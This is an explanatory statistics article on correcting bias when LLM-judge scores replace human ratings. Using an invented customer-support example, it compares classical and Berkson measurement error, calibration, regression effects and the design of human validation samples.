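# Correcting bias when automated judges stand in for human ratings: do Berkson measurement error methods apply?

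## Judge scores as substitutes for human ratings, and two kinds of measurement error

An automated judge is a program, usually a large language model, that grades another model's outputs. Evaluators usually want to know how people would rate those outputs, but human raters are slow and expensive. A judge can grade thousands of outputs for little money, so evaluators use its grades as a substitute for human ratings.

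Statisticians have studied substitute measurements for more than a century under the name "measurement error", often in medicine, where a questionnaire may stand in for a person's true diet or a prediction for a missing date of diagnosis. One branch of that work deals with "Berkson" error, in which true values scatter around an assigned or predicted one, and has produced methods for analysing data in which predictions replace missing values. Whether those methods suit automated judges depends on the kind of error a judge makes.

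### A judge for 2,000 answers

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' support questions, and wants to know how helpful the answers are. It collects 2,000 answers, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 5. Human raters then score a random 200 of those answers on the same scale.

S is the judge score, and H is the human rating that the raters give an answer or would give if they saw it. The labelled sample is the 200 answers for which both H and S are observed (m = 200). The other 1,800, for which only S is observed, form the unlabelled set (n = 1,800). The company may also want to use H to explain an outcome Y, such as whether the customer reopens the ticket within a week. The covariates Z are observed features such as the answer's length, its topic or the model version that wrote it.

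H is a human rating, which may differ from the truth about an answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats human evaluation as the ground truth and assumes that raters agree or that some protocol settles their disagreements. If raters make mistakes, a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the annotator rather than with the correct answer, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Defining H as the human rating separates the judge's error relative to H from any error in H itself, which correcting the judge towards H cannot fix.

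Say the labelled sample comes out as follows, in invented figures, with a variance of 1.17 among the human ratings.

| Judge score S | Labelled answers | Average human rating | Average of H − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 40 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 80 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

The judge's average here is 3.70 and the raters' is 3.19. If the company reports the judge's average over all 2,000 answers as its assistant's helpfulness, it is using a naive estimate, which treats judge scores as if they were human ratings.

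Researchers commonly use judge scores in place of human ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes researchers who check a judge against a small human sample, report an agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa, and then run their tests on the raw judge scores, as if high agreement made them as good as human ones. But judges systematically favour longer or more confident responses, responses in a certain position, and their own outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) calls the naive estimate, which uses the raw judge scores, systematically biased. More judge scores don't help, because the naive estimate converges to a different quantity from the one the evaluator wants to measure. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) makes that point about predicted data in general,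 and adds that the problem persists even when predictions and true values correlate highly.

### Classical error and Berkson error

Under classical error, the score is the truth plus noise:

S = H + e, where e averages zero and is unrelated to H.

Under Berkson error, the truth is the score plus a remainder:

H = S + U, where U averages zero and is unrelated to S.

It is tempting to read these as one equation with a term moved across the equals sign. The conditions on the error are what separate them. Noise that is unrelated to H has to be related to S, since it is part of S. The spread of the scores differs too, as Muff, Riebler and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA*, show:

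Var(S) = Var(H) + Var(e) under classical error,

Var(H) = Var(S) + Var(U) under Berkson error.

So scores with classical error vary more than the human ratings, and scores with Berkson error vary less.

A blood pressure reading at a single clinic visit is a typical case of classical error, since it equals the patient's long-term pressure plus that day's fluctuation. The other model comes from Joseph Berkson, head of the biometry unit at the Mayo Clinic, who published *Are There Two Regressions?* in 1950. According to Freedman, in *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology*, Berkson's example was the volume of a preparation that an experimenter pipettes into a test tube. The experimenter aims for a nominal dose, say 10 millilitres, and records 10 for every tube, but the true doses scatter around 10. Because the recorded number is set before the tube is filled, the scatter is unrelated to it.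 Berkson showed that fitting a line to such controlled observations requires different treatment from fitting one to samples from an existing population.

Muff and colleagues give a larger example from a rainforest in Malaysia. Ecologists grew seedlings in fifteen shadehouses, each set to one of three target light levels. The analysis used these three recorded values, although the actual light varied from one shadehouse to another.

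Carroll and Ruppert's (2002) course notes on measurement error give a rule of thumb that a nominal value somebody assigns suggests Berkson error, while a direct measurement that can be repeated suggests classical error. By this rule, a judge's error is closer to classical, because the judge reads the answer it scores and an evaluator can run it again. Statisticians also often use the classical model for human experts' estimates, according to *Addressing complex structures of measurement error arising in the exposure assessment* (2025), and these estimates are perhaps the closest equivalent to a judge's scores in the older literature.

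The company's judge fits neither model, though. Under Berkson error, H − S would be unrelated to S, but it falls from +0.6 to −1.0 as S rises. Under classical error, S − H would average zero and be unrelated to H, but it averages 0.51. Even after the company subtracts that constant leniency, S − H still tends to fall as H rises (their covariance is −0.42). Carroll and Ruppert warn that in some cases neither model holds exactly, and a raw judge score seems to be such a case.

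### Why a fitted prediction has Berkson error

The same error appears when a prediction replaces a missing value, even though nobody sets a nominal dose. *Mission Imputable* (Grosser, Lotspeich and Garcia, 2023) studies Huntington disease, an inherited disorder in which the date of diagnosis matters for tracking decline. About 78% of the people in its data had no diagnosis yet. The method replaces each missing diagnosis time with the average time expected for people with the same traits who had gone undiagnosed for at least as long. Two people with identical records get the same predicted time, but their true times differ, so each true time is the prediction plus a personal remainder (H = S + U in the notation used here).

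The company can do the same with its judge by replacing every score of 4 with 3.4, the average human rating among labelled answers that scored 4, and treating the other scores likewise. The result is the calibrated score, E[H|S], or E[H|S,Z] if the calculation includes covariates. The remainder now averages zero at every score. This has to happen whenever the fit is good, because if answers with a calibrated score of 3.4 tended to have positive remainders, a better fit would raise that score. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022) explain more generally in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* that the calibrated value has Berkson error and the raw measurement usually does not.

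The smaller spread follows from the averaging. Eighty labelled answers share the value 3.4, although people gave some of them a 2 and others a 5. The variance of the human ratings splits into two parts,

Var(H) = Var(E[H|S]) + average variance of H within each score,

which comes to 1.17 = 0.47 + 0.70 for the company. The calibrated scores carry only the 0.47. Freedman reports a starker case, in which an equation predicts people's potassium intake (on a log scale) from a food questionnaire, sex and age. The predictions have a variance of 0.0239 and the remainders 0.0682, so the predictions show about a quarter of the variation in true intake.

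The first of two qualifications for judges is that "unrelated" can have a stronger or a weaker meaning. Freedman's definition requires U to be independent of the score. *Generalized measurement error* requires only that the true value average out to the score at each value of the score, E[H|S] = S. Calibration guarantees only this weaker property. On a scale that stops at 5, an answer with a calibrated score of 4.0 cannot have a remainder above +1, while one at 1.6 can have a remainder of +3.4. The distribution of U therefore changes with the score even though its average doesn't, so a method that uses one distribution of U for all items assumes more than calibration guarantees.

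The other qualification is that the company has to estimate its calibration from 200 answers. *Measurement error in two-stage analyses, with application to air pollution epidemiology* (2012) splits the error in a predicted exposure into a Berkson-like part, which would remain even with unlimited data, and a classical-like part, which comes from fitting the prediction model to a finite sample. The average of 1.6 for answers that scored 1 comes from ten ratings and has a standard error of about 0.26, if the ratings vary within that score as much as they do on average. Any error in that average carries over to every unlabelled answer with the same score. The claim that a well-fitted prediction has Berkson error therefore holds for large labelled samples but is only roughly true for small ones.

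### Berkson error always correlates with the truth

An evaluator who checks a judge may plot its errors against the human ratings, find a clear slope, and conclude that the Berkson model is out of the question. That conclusion is too quick. Take H = S + U with U unrelated to S, so that Cov(U,S) = 0. Then

Cov(U,H) = Cov(U, S + U) = Cov(U,S) + Var(U) = Var(U).

Unless the score is perfect, Var(U) is above zero and the error U correlates with H, the quantity the score is meant to measure. The correlation is the square root of Var(U)/Var(H), which is 0.77 for the company's calibrated scores and 0.86 for Freedman's potassium equation. For the company's scores, the error is the human rating minus the calibrated score, so among answers with a score of 3.4, those that people rated 5 have an error of +1.6 and those that people rated 2 have an error of −1.4.

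Hyslop and Imbens (2000), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, consider survey respondents who don't know the exact figure and report their best estimate. Such respondents make errors that have no correlation with the figures they report but must correlate with the true figures. Machine-learning predictions show the same pattern. *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning* describes models that predict too high when the true value is low and too low when it is high, and calls this Berkson-type error.

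A positive correlation between H − S and H is therefore weak evidence of Berkson error. The company's raw scores also show one (the covariance is +0.42), but their error is not Berkson. A negative correlation would rule out Berkson error, because under Berkson error the covariance equals the variance of H − S, which cannot be negative. It would mean that the judge's scores are too low for bad answers and too high for good ones.

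It matters whether the error is related to the score, the covariates or the outcome. Calibrating on S alone removes only the relation with the score. Suppose half the labelled answers that scored 4 are long, and that people gave the long ones 3.1 on average and the short ones 3.7. The calibrated value is then 3.4, and the remainder averages −0.3 for long answers and +0.3 for short ones, so it is related to length even though it averages zero at that score. Including length in the calibration removes this relation. As Boe and colleagues explain, a calibrated value of the form E[H|S,Z] has a remainder that is guaranteed to be uncorrelated with the covariates Z. The remainder may still be correlated with the outcome.

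### Nondifferential error, error rates and semiparametric methods

Measurement-error methods usually assume that the error is nondifferential, meaning that once H and Z are known, the judge score adds no information about the outcome Y. Carroll and Ruppert put this informally by saying that nobody would bother to record the stand-in if the real thing were available. Nutrition researchers often justify the assumption by timing. Boe and colleagues find it reasonable when people report their diet before any diagnosis, since the illness cannot then have affected the report.

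Scoring answers before the outcome occurs gives less protection against differential error when a judge does the scoring. Suppose the company's judge scores a confident tone highly and the human raters ignore tone. If a confident answer also makes customers less likely to reopen a ticket, then S helps predict Y even among answers with the same H and length. The error is differential, even though the judge scored every answer before any customer came back. A judge that reads the whole conversation, including a closing complaint that the raters never saw, would violate the assumption of nondifferential error more directly.

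Many judges return only a yes or a no. Lee and colleagues describe such a judge by its sensitivity (q1), the share of truly good outputs it accepts, and its specificity (q0), the share of truly bad outputs it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured both kinds of mistake for Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked short science answers against lists of ten required elements. Zhu had built the answers, so he knew which elements each one contained without needing raters. The model accepted 10.4% of the absent elements (a specificity of 89.6%) and rejected 0.1% of the present ones (a sensitivity of 99.9%).

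A raw yes/no verdict from an imperfect judge cannot have Berkson error, because every item given a "yes", coded as 1, would have to be good. It cannot have classical error either, because the error depends on the truth. A good item's verdict can be too low but never too high, and the reverse holds for a bad item. Calibration replaces each verdict with the proportion of items receiving it that are good. With slightly more than half of Zhu's elements present, a "yes" becomes about 0.92 and a "no" becomes nearly 0. The difference between the truth and the calibrated value then averages zero for both verdicts.

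A semiparametric method models the quantity of interest and leaves other parts of the problem unspecified. Grosser and colleagues specify how a patient's test scores depend on the time to diagnosis, but they let the imputation error U follow any distribution. This flexibility would be useful for judge scores. The answers that a judge scores 5 might be mostly excellent with a few confident fabrications among them, which would give U a long tail on one side that a bell curve can't match. Grosser and colleagues still assume the Berkson model, in which the truth equals the prediction plus U.

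Their predictions come from a model fitted to the missing quantity. A judge working from a prompt and a rubric usually hasn't been fitted to the company's raters, so there is no reason to expect its raw scores to behave like fitted predictions, and calibration only partly makes up for this. The question is which assumptions of the Berkson methods raw and calibrated judge scores meet, and what an evaluator can use in place of the assumptions they fail.

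## What each kind of error does to averages, thresholds and regressions

Before correcting its scores, the company has to decide how it will use them, because an error that does no harm in one use can badly distort another. It might report the average rating of its answers, or the share that people would rate 5. It might ask whether helpful answers lead to fewer reopened tickets, or whether its answers about billing are better than those about technical faults. It might also use the judge to pick the best of several draft replies.

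Epidemiologists face the same choice when they use predicted values. *Use and misuse of predicted values in epidemiologic data analyses (TG4)*, a talk, distinguishes three uses: describing a distribution, comparing groups, and explaining an outcome. It warns that ignoring the prediction error can bias the estimate, its standard error, or both. Freedman adds that classical and Berkson error have opposite effects on percentiles and regression slopes.

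In the derivations below, S stands for whichever score the company analyses, raw or calibrated. The errors e and U average zero.

### Averages

An average survives either kind of error:

E[S] = E[H] + E[e] = E[H] under classical error,

E[H] = E[S] + E[U] = E[S] under Berkson error.

Calibration removes the raw judge's leniency of 0.51, so the average of the calibrated scores is an unbiased estimate of the average human rating.

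If the company treats its 2,000 calibrated scores as human ratings, it gets a standard error for the average of √(0.47/2,000), or about 0.015. This is too small because the company estimated the calibration from 200 labelled answers, whose ratings have a variance of 0.70 within each score. Including that uncertainty gives √(0.47/2,000 + 0.70/200), or about 0.061, which is about four times as large.

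### The share above a threshold

Companies often care more about the share of very good or very bad answers than about the average. That share depends on how spread out the scores are, and calibrated scores are not spread out enough.

Suppose human ratings H follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and calibrated scores S follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.64. A threshold of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean of H, and 15.9% of human ratings exceed it. The standard deviation of S is only 0.8, so the same threshold is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean of S, and 10.6% of calibrated scores exceed it. Classical error makes this share too large instead. Scores with classical error and a reliability of 0.64, meaning that Var(H) is 64% of Var(S), have a standard deviation of 1.25, and 21.2% of them exceed 1. The share below a low threshold is also too small under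 Berkson error and too large under classical error.

The company's case is more extreme. Its calibrated scores go no higher than 4.0, so estimating the share of answers that people rate 5 by counting those scores would give zero, even though raters gave some answers a 5.

Freedman's remedy is to stretch the predictions away from their mean until their variance matches that of the true values. For the potassium equation, this means multiplying each prediction's distance from the mean by 1.96. Stretching corrects the mean and the variance, but not the shape of the distribution. The company would still have only five calibrated values, spaced further apart.

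Calibrating the quantity the company wants is safer. For each judge score, the company can calculate the share of labelled answers that people rated 5, then average those shares over all 2,000 answers. This turns the threshold question into a question about an average, which Berkson error leaves unbiased. In the normal example, the probability that an answer exceeds 1 depends on its score S and the variance of U (0.36), and averaging these probabilities gives the correct 15.9%.

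### The score as a covariate in a linear regression

Suppose the company now wants to use helpfulness to explain an outcome, such as how many minutes a customer later spends on the phone with support. The true relation is

Y = α + βH + ε,

and the company regresses Y on S because it lacks H. The slope from such a regression is Cov(S,Y)/Var(S). If the error is nondifferential, S is unrelated to ε, and under classical error

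slope = β Cov(H + e, H)/Var(S) = β Var(H)/(Var(H) + Var(e)).

The fraction is the reliability of the score. The noise widens the spread of S without bringing S any closer to Y, so the slope shrinks towards zero. Under Berkson error

slope = β Cov(S, S + U)/Var(S) = β Var(S)/Var(S) = β.

The slope is right even though every individual score may be wrong.

Arslan (2026) checked both results by simulation in *Berkson Error*. Each of the 1,000 simulated datasets had 3,000 observations and a true slope of 0.8. With classical error and a reliability of about 0.67, the estimated slope averaged 0.538, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained 0.8. When a predicted value replaced the true one, the slope averaged 0.802, and 96.1% of the intervals contained 0.8.

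The unbiased slope is less precise than the one the true values would give. In Arslan's set-up, the predictions have half the variance of the true values, and the variation they miss adds to the noise in Y. Together these make the standard error a little more than twice as large, which is like losing nearly four-fifths of the observations. Classical error also reduces a study's power, as *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* points out. Ordinary regression software reports the larger standard error correctly in Arslan's simulation because the prediction formula there is known exactly. A formula estimated from a small sample needs a further adjustment.

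Arslan also took the scores with classical error and multiplied their distance from the mean by the reliability. The slope then averaged 0.800, and 94.4% of intervals contained the true value. This is the simplest form of calibration, and it works because the shrunken score has Berkson error. Shrinking each covariate separately does not work when several have error.

The company's raw scores have neither kind of error, but the same algebra applies to them. As long as the error is nondifferential, the slope on any score equals β times the slope from regressing H on that score. Regressing H on the raw judge scores gives a slope of 0.63, so the company would find 63% of the true effect. Regressing H on the calibrated scores gives a slope of 1, so the company would find the full effect.

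All of this depends on the error being nondifferential, and an unrecorded common cause is enough to break that condition. Hard questions, for instance, probably get less helpful answers and also lead to longer phone calls. If C is the difficulty of the question, and nobody recorded it, then

Y = α + βH + γC + ε,

and the two regressions give

β + γ Cov(C,H)/Var(H) with human ratings,

β + γ Cov(C,S)/Var(S) with calibrated scores.

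Both slopes mix the effect of helpfulness with that of difficulty, but in different amounts. Suppose H has variance 1 and S has variance 0.64. If difficulty is related only to the part of H that the score captures, it has the same covariance with H and S, and the unwanted term is 56% larger with calibrated scores. If difficulty is related only to the remainder U, the unwanted term disappears with calibrated scores. So even when the calibration is perfect, a regression on calibrated scores may not reproduce the regression the company would have run with human ratings. Observational data nearly always contain some unrecorded common cause, so this seriously limits the claim that Berkson error in a covariate is harmless.

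### Covariates in logistic and other nonlinear models

Many outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a customer reopens a ticket, and analysts usually model them with logistic regression. If g is the curve that relates H to the average outcome, then an analyst who has only S sees

E[Y|S] = E[g(S + U)|S],

which is the curve averaged over all the human ratings that could lie behind that score. For a straight line, the average of g(S + U) is g(S). For a curve it usually isn't.

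How much this matters depends on the curve and on U. When the outcome grows exponentially with H and U is normal, the average outcome at a score is

exp(α + βS + β²Var(U|S)/2).

The last term shifts only the intercept if U has the same variance at every score, but it makes the slope wrong if the variance changes with the score. Calibration doesn't ensure that the variance is constant, and on a scale from 1 to 5 the variance probably does change. *Biases in estimating the effect of cumulative exposure in log-linear models* (2000) found that giving every worker the average exposure for their job can substantially bias log-linear models of yes/no outcomes but leaves linear models unbiased.

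In logistic regression, the estimated slope shrinks toward zero even when the variance is constant. For normal U, a standard approximation is that the estimated slope equals the true slope divided by √(1 + 0.35β²Var(U)). Suppose each extra rating point lowers the log-odds of a reopened ticket by 1, which multiplies the odds by 0.37. With the company's Var(U) of 0.70, the estimated slope would be about −0.90 instead of −1, an error many evaluators could accept. A true slope of −3 would be estimated as about −1.7.

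Schennach (2013), in *Regressions with Berkson Errors in Covariates*, simulated a deliberately hard case. The true curve, g(h) = |h|h, is nearly flat around zero and steep on either side, and the Berkson error had about the same standard deviation as the observed covariate. Flexible polynomials that ignored the error, fitted to each of 100 samples of 500 observations, missed the flat middle and came out close to a straight line. An item with an observed score of zero may have a true value well to either side, where the curve is steep, so the average outcome rises with a slope of about 0.9 at that score, while the true curve's slope at zero is zero. A larger sample would estimate the wrong shape more precisely but would not correct it.

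Schennach's estimator recovered the curve well without knowledge of the distribution of the error U. It needs an instrument, here another observable effect of the true value, which can be noisy or even biased as long as its noise is unrelated to the other errors. Most alternatives require some knowledge of the distribution of U. Wang (2004), in *Estimation of nonlinear models with Berkson measurement errors*, assumes a distribution with a few unknown parameters and finds the values that best match the average and spread of the outcome at each score. An evaluator with a labelled sample has more information than either method assumes, because the labelled answers show how U is distributed.

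Knowing the distribution doesn't always help. Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression*, studied brain cancer and magnetic fields at work using the job histories of 813 Canadians, 165 of them with brain cancer. Nobody had measured their individual exposures, so the usual approach assigns each person the average exposure for their occupation. The researchers simulated individual exposures from a gamma distribution, generated cancer cases from them with known odds ratios between 1 and 1.5, and tried to recover those ratios.

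In ordinary logistic regression, averaging the likelihood over all of a person's possible exposures left almost no bias and did better than plugging in any single summary of exposure. Among those summaries, the arithmetic mean was best. In an earlier study by the same team, with lognormal exposures, the geometric mean was best, so the best summary to use depends on the shape of the error distribution.

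The adjustment failed in conditional logistic regression, which compares each case only with controls matched on traits such as age and sex. None of the methods Oraby and colleagues tried gave accurate estimates there, and they call the problem open. An evaluator who fits a model that compares answers only within the same prompt would be using this kind of regression.

### The score as the outcome

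Often the score is the outcome in the regression. For example, the company may want to know whether answers about billing are better than answers about technical faults, so the explanatory variable Z is topic. The two kinds of error then swap the effects they have when the score is the explanatory variable.

Under classical error that is unrelated to Z,

E[S|Z] = E[H|Z] + E[e|Z] = E[H|Z],

so every group average is right and so is every gap between groups. The noise only makes the gaps less precise. Economists make use of this. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) considers researchers who suspect that some background variable distorts a comparison but who have only a noisy measure of it. Adding the noisy variable as a covariate does little to remove the distortion, because its slope shrinks. Making it the outcome, and checking whether it differs between the groups, is generally a more powerful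 test.

Under Berkson error,

E[H|Z] = E[S|Z] + E[U|Z].

The gap in average score between two groups is correct only if U has the same average in both. Calibrating on the judge score alone usually leaves some of the difference between topics in U, as with the long and short answers that scored 4. If the calibration included topic, then E[U|S,Z] = 0, so E[U|Z] = 0 and the gap is correct.

Suppose people rate billing answers 3.6 on average and technical answers 2.8, with equal numbers of each. If topic adds no information about the score once H is known, and the average score rises in a straight line with H, the gap in the score is the true gap multiplied by Cov(S,H)/Var(H). For scores with Berkson error, Cov(S,H) equals Var(S), so the company's calibrated scores would show a gap of 0.8 × 0.47/1.17, or 0.32. The missing 0.48 is in the remainder, which averages +0.24 for billing answers and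 −0.24 for technical answers. The raw judge scores have a covariance of 0.76 with the human ratings, so they would show a gap of 0.52. Calibrating on the score alone therefore corrects the overall average but makes this comparison worse.

Hyslop and Imbens described the reversal in 2001, in the journal version of their paper on survey respondents who report best estimates. Errors in these estimates do not bias a regression when the report is the covariate, but they bias the slope towards zero when the report is the outcome. Hyslop and Imbens stress in the working paper that the bias depends on the respondent's "information set", which is what the respondent knew when making the estimate. For a calibrated judge score, the information set is whatever went into the calibration, so including the group matters.

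In Freedman's example with real data, a calibration equation predicted people's potassium density (potassium per calorie) from a food questionnaire, sex and age, but not education. Among 50-year-old women, predicted potassium density was 6% higher for those with postgraduate education than for those who had stopped at high school, while an unbiased reference estimate put the difference at 22%. Freedman's correction, "inverse regression calibration", undoes the shrinkage by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by 0.226, the share of the variance in true values that the predictions explain. The corrected predictions have classical error, which is harmless in an outcome. The corrected difference was 30%, which is too large but closer to the reference estimate. The same shrinkage reduces the gaps between models when one calibration is used for all of them.

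*Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning* predicts average schooling in 2,457 Mexican municipalities from tweets, then relates it to wealth, using schooling as either the outcome or the explanatory variable. With true schooling, the slope is 0.740 in both regressions.

| Schooling variable | Slope with schooling as outcome | Slope with schooling as covariate |
|---|---|---|
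| True values | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Predictions | 0.549 | 0.794 |
| Predictions trained to avoid shrinkage | 0.748 | 0.577 |

The predictions explain 70% of the variance in schooling, so nondifferential Berkson error would have given a slope of about 0.52 with the predictions as the outcome and left it at 0.740 with them as the covariate. Both estimates are 6 or 7% higher, probably because the tweets carry information about wealth beyond what schooling explains. The tweets account for 64% of the variation in wealth, while true schooling accounts for only 57%, so the error is partly differential.

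The last row comes from retraining the model with a penalty for predicting too high in the least educated places and too low in the most educated ones. This corrected the outcome regression but biased the covariate regression. The correction worked less well for the share of American adults with a high school degree, where the outcome slope rose only from 0.320 to 0.362, against a true slope of 0.487. The company will therefore probably need different versions of its scores for different analyses.

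The error can widen or reverse the gap instead of shrinking it. If a judge overrates long answers and the calibration leaves out length, the calibrated scores can be higher for long answers even when people rate those answers lower. *A Warning About Using Predicted Values From Regression Models for Epidemiologic Inquiry* used simulations and observational data to show that a predicted outcome can bias an estimated treatment effect in any direction.

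Regression results can change with the language model and prompt used to label the data. *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes 10,000 bills from the US Congress that several GPT models sorted by policy area, under several prompts. When these labels were regressed on features of the bill's sponsor, such as party, the t-statistics differed in size, significance and sign across models and prompts. In a similar exercise with speeches about immigration, the estimated gap in tone between the parties also changed in size and significance. If labelling mistakes were unrelated to the sponsor given the true label, switching labellers could change the size of a gap but not its sign, so long as each labeller beat chance. Some of the sign changes may be noise around effects close to zero, but evaluators still have little reason to assume that a judge's mistakes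 are unrelated to the groups they want to compare.

### Picking the best-scored answer

The company may generate several drafts and send the customer the one with the highest score. With Berkson error, the expected human rating of that draft equals its score, because the choice depends only on the scores and E[H|S] = S at every score.

With classical error the winner tends to be worse than its score, because a draft can win by being good or by getting lucky noise. If H and e are both normal and μ is the average rating, the expected rating is

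E[H|S] = μ + reliability × (S − μ).

Psychologists call this Kelley's formula, and Arslan applied the same shrinkage to his noisy scores. The gap between the best draft's score and its expected rating grows with the number of drafts. If human ratings have a variance of 1 and the scores have a reliability of 0.64, the best-scored of 10 drafts has a score 1.9 above the mean on average and an expected rating 1.2 above it. With 100 drafts, the figures are 3.1 and 2.0.

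Calibrating on the score alone usually leaves the choice of draft unchanged, because a higher raw score still means a higher calibrated one. But it changes what the company can claim about the draft, since one that its judge scores 5 has an expected human rating of 4.0. Some of the shortfall returns when the calibration is based on few labelled answers, because a few generous ratings may have put the group with the highest calibrated score on top.

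### Where the Berkson literature and model evaluation part ways

Most of the literature on Berkson error concerns mismeasured covariates. Schennach, Wang, and Oraby and colleagues all study this case, as do Grosser and colleagues in their work on Huntington disease. The common belief that Berkson error causes no bias comes from linear models with a mismeasured covariate, and Freedman calls that belief wrong as a general rule.

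Evaluators mostly use scores in other ways. They report averages, including win rates, which average yes/no verdicts. They report pass rates, which are the share of scores above a threshold. They also compare two models or two kinds of prompt, with the score as the outcome. The best-known result about Berkson error applies when the score is a predictor, which is seldom how evaluators use it, and Berkson error biases both pass rates and comparisons.

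The table sets out the effects, assuming that errors average zero and are nondifferential.

| Use of the score | Classical error (S = H + e) | Berkson error (H = S + U) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Share above a high threshold or below a low one | Too large | Too small |
| Covariate in a linear regression | Slope multiplied by the reliability | Unbiased slope, less precise |
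| Covariate in a logistic or other nonlinear model | Biased, usually towards zero | Can be biased, depending on the curve and the distribution of U |
| Outcome, including gaps between groups | Unbiased, less precise | Gaps shrink unless the calibration included the group |
| Expected rating of the best-scored item | Lower than its score | Equal to its score |

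## Collecting the human ratings that a correction needs

All the corrections so far apply what the company learns from 200 rated answers to 1,800 that nobody rated. This works only if the rated answers resemble the others, or if the company knows how its selection made them differ.

### Random samples and known probabilities

The safest way to choose is to draw the 200 at random from all 2,000. Many teams would rather spend their raters' time on the answers the judge was unsure of, because it probably makes more mistakes there. Suppose the company's judge also reports whether it is sure of each score, and that the full picture, which the company can't see, is this:

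| | Judge sure | Judge unsure | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Average judge score | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Average human rating | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

If raters label 200 answers from the unsure group only, their average rating is 2.4, but the average for all answers is 3.2. Using these labels to correct the judge also gives an estimate that is too low. The judge is 0.9 too lenient in this group, and subtracting 0.9 from its overall average of 3.7 gives 2.8. More labels from the same group would make this estimate more precise but would not remove its bias. Calibrating each judge score separately would fail too, unless answers with the same score get the same average human rating whether or not the judge was sure.

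The company can still favour unsure answers if it gives every answer a known chance of selection. Say it draws 100 of the 400 unsure answers (a chance of 1/4) and 100 of the 1,600 sure ones (1/16). Each labelled answer gets a weight of one divided by its chance, so an unsure answer stands for 4 answers and a sure one for 16. The weighted average is

(100 × 4 × 2.4 + 100 × 16 × 3.4)/2,000 = 3.2,

which is correct. Without the weights the company would get 2.9, or 3.05 if it subtracted the unweighted leniency of 0.65 from the judge's average.

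*Measurement with Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) gives two conditions for this. First, labelled and unlabelled items must be comparable after adjusting for the recorded features that determined the chance of selection ("missing at random"). Second, every item must have had some chance of being labelled. Social scientists often break the second condition by labelling only texts that contain certain keywords, which is a problem because a language model's mistakes are plausibly related to the words in a text. A company that labels only the answers customers complained about breaks the same condition.

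### Strata, and several answers to one prompt

Groups that a company samples separately, like the sure and unsure answers, are called strata. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested ways of dividing labels among strata, using GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The researchers grouped the answers by GPT-5.5's stated confidence, simulated 5,000 audits of 200 labels each, and weighted each stratum by its size. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each stratum got the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when labels were divided in proportion to stratum size.

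A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was much worse than using no strata. Most answers fell into a few confidence levels, but equal allocation put most of the labels in the other levels. The stated confidence didn't have to be accurate, because it was used only to sort the answers into strata.

The most precise design, Neyman allocation, gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of whatever the labels measure. In the audits it reduced the error only to 2.41 points, even with perfect knowledge of those standard deviations. Suppose the gap between rating and score in the company's data has a standard deviation of 0.7 when the judge is sure and 1.5 when it isn't. The products are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30, so the company would label about 130 sure answers and 70 unsure ones. The standard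 error of the estimated leniency would then be 0.061, compared with 0.066 for a plain random sample. The gain is equivalent to about 40 extra labels, which is useful but hardly enough to justify the risk that somebody may later analyse the data without the weights.

The gain is larger when a judge is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. In *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, Duan and Pelger collect more human labels for items on which several models disagree, since the models tend to get those items wrong. They first label a random pilot sample, then use it to set the probability of labeling each remaining item. In one simulation, the models were accurate on typical inputs and badly wrong on extreme ones. With the ideal probabilities and model weights, 95% intervals were 62% shorter than with human labels alone. With probabilities and weights estimated from a pilot of 125 labels,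 too few to measure rare failures well, the intervals were only about 10% shorter and contained the true value 87.6% of the time.

A pilot also complicates the estimate, because its results determine where later labels go. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* therefore treats the pilot answers as known and uses the later labels to estimate only the rest of each stratum.

Answers to the same prompt form a cluster, and the judge's errors on them are often correlated. Suppose the company has four answers to each of 500 prompts, and the errors on two answers to one prompt have a correlation of 0.3. Labelling all four answers to 50 prompts gives about as much information as labelling 200/(1 + 3 × 0.3), or 105, answers to separate prompts. To estimate an average, it is better to label one answer from each of 200 prompts. If raters do label whole clusters, the prompt becomes the sampling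 unit, so standard errors have to be clustered by prompt and any bootstrap has to resample whole prompts.

To compare models on the same prompts, Arawjo advises labelling every model's answer to each sampled prompt, because his corrected tests for paired data need all of those labels.

### How many ratings to collect

The value of judge scores depends on how well they predict human ratings. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human ratings that would be as informative as m ratings combined with judge scores for all N items:

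effective ratings = m/(1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between judge scores and human ratings. For the company ρ² is about 0.41, so 200 ratings and 2,000 judge scores are worth nearly 320 ratings. Even unlimited judge scores would only raise that to about 340. To get the standard error of the average down to 0.05, the company would need about 305 ratings with the judge's help and about 470 without it.

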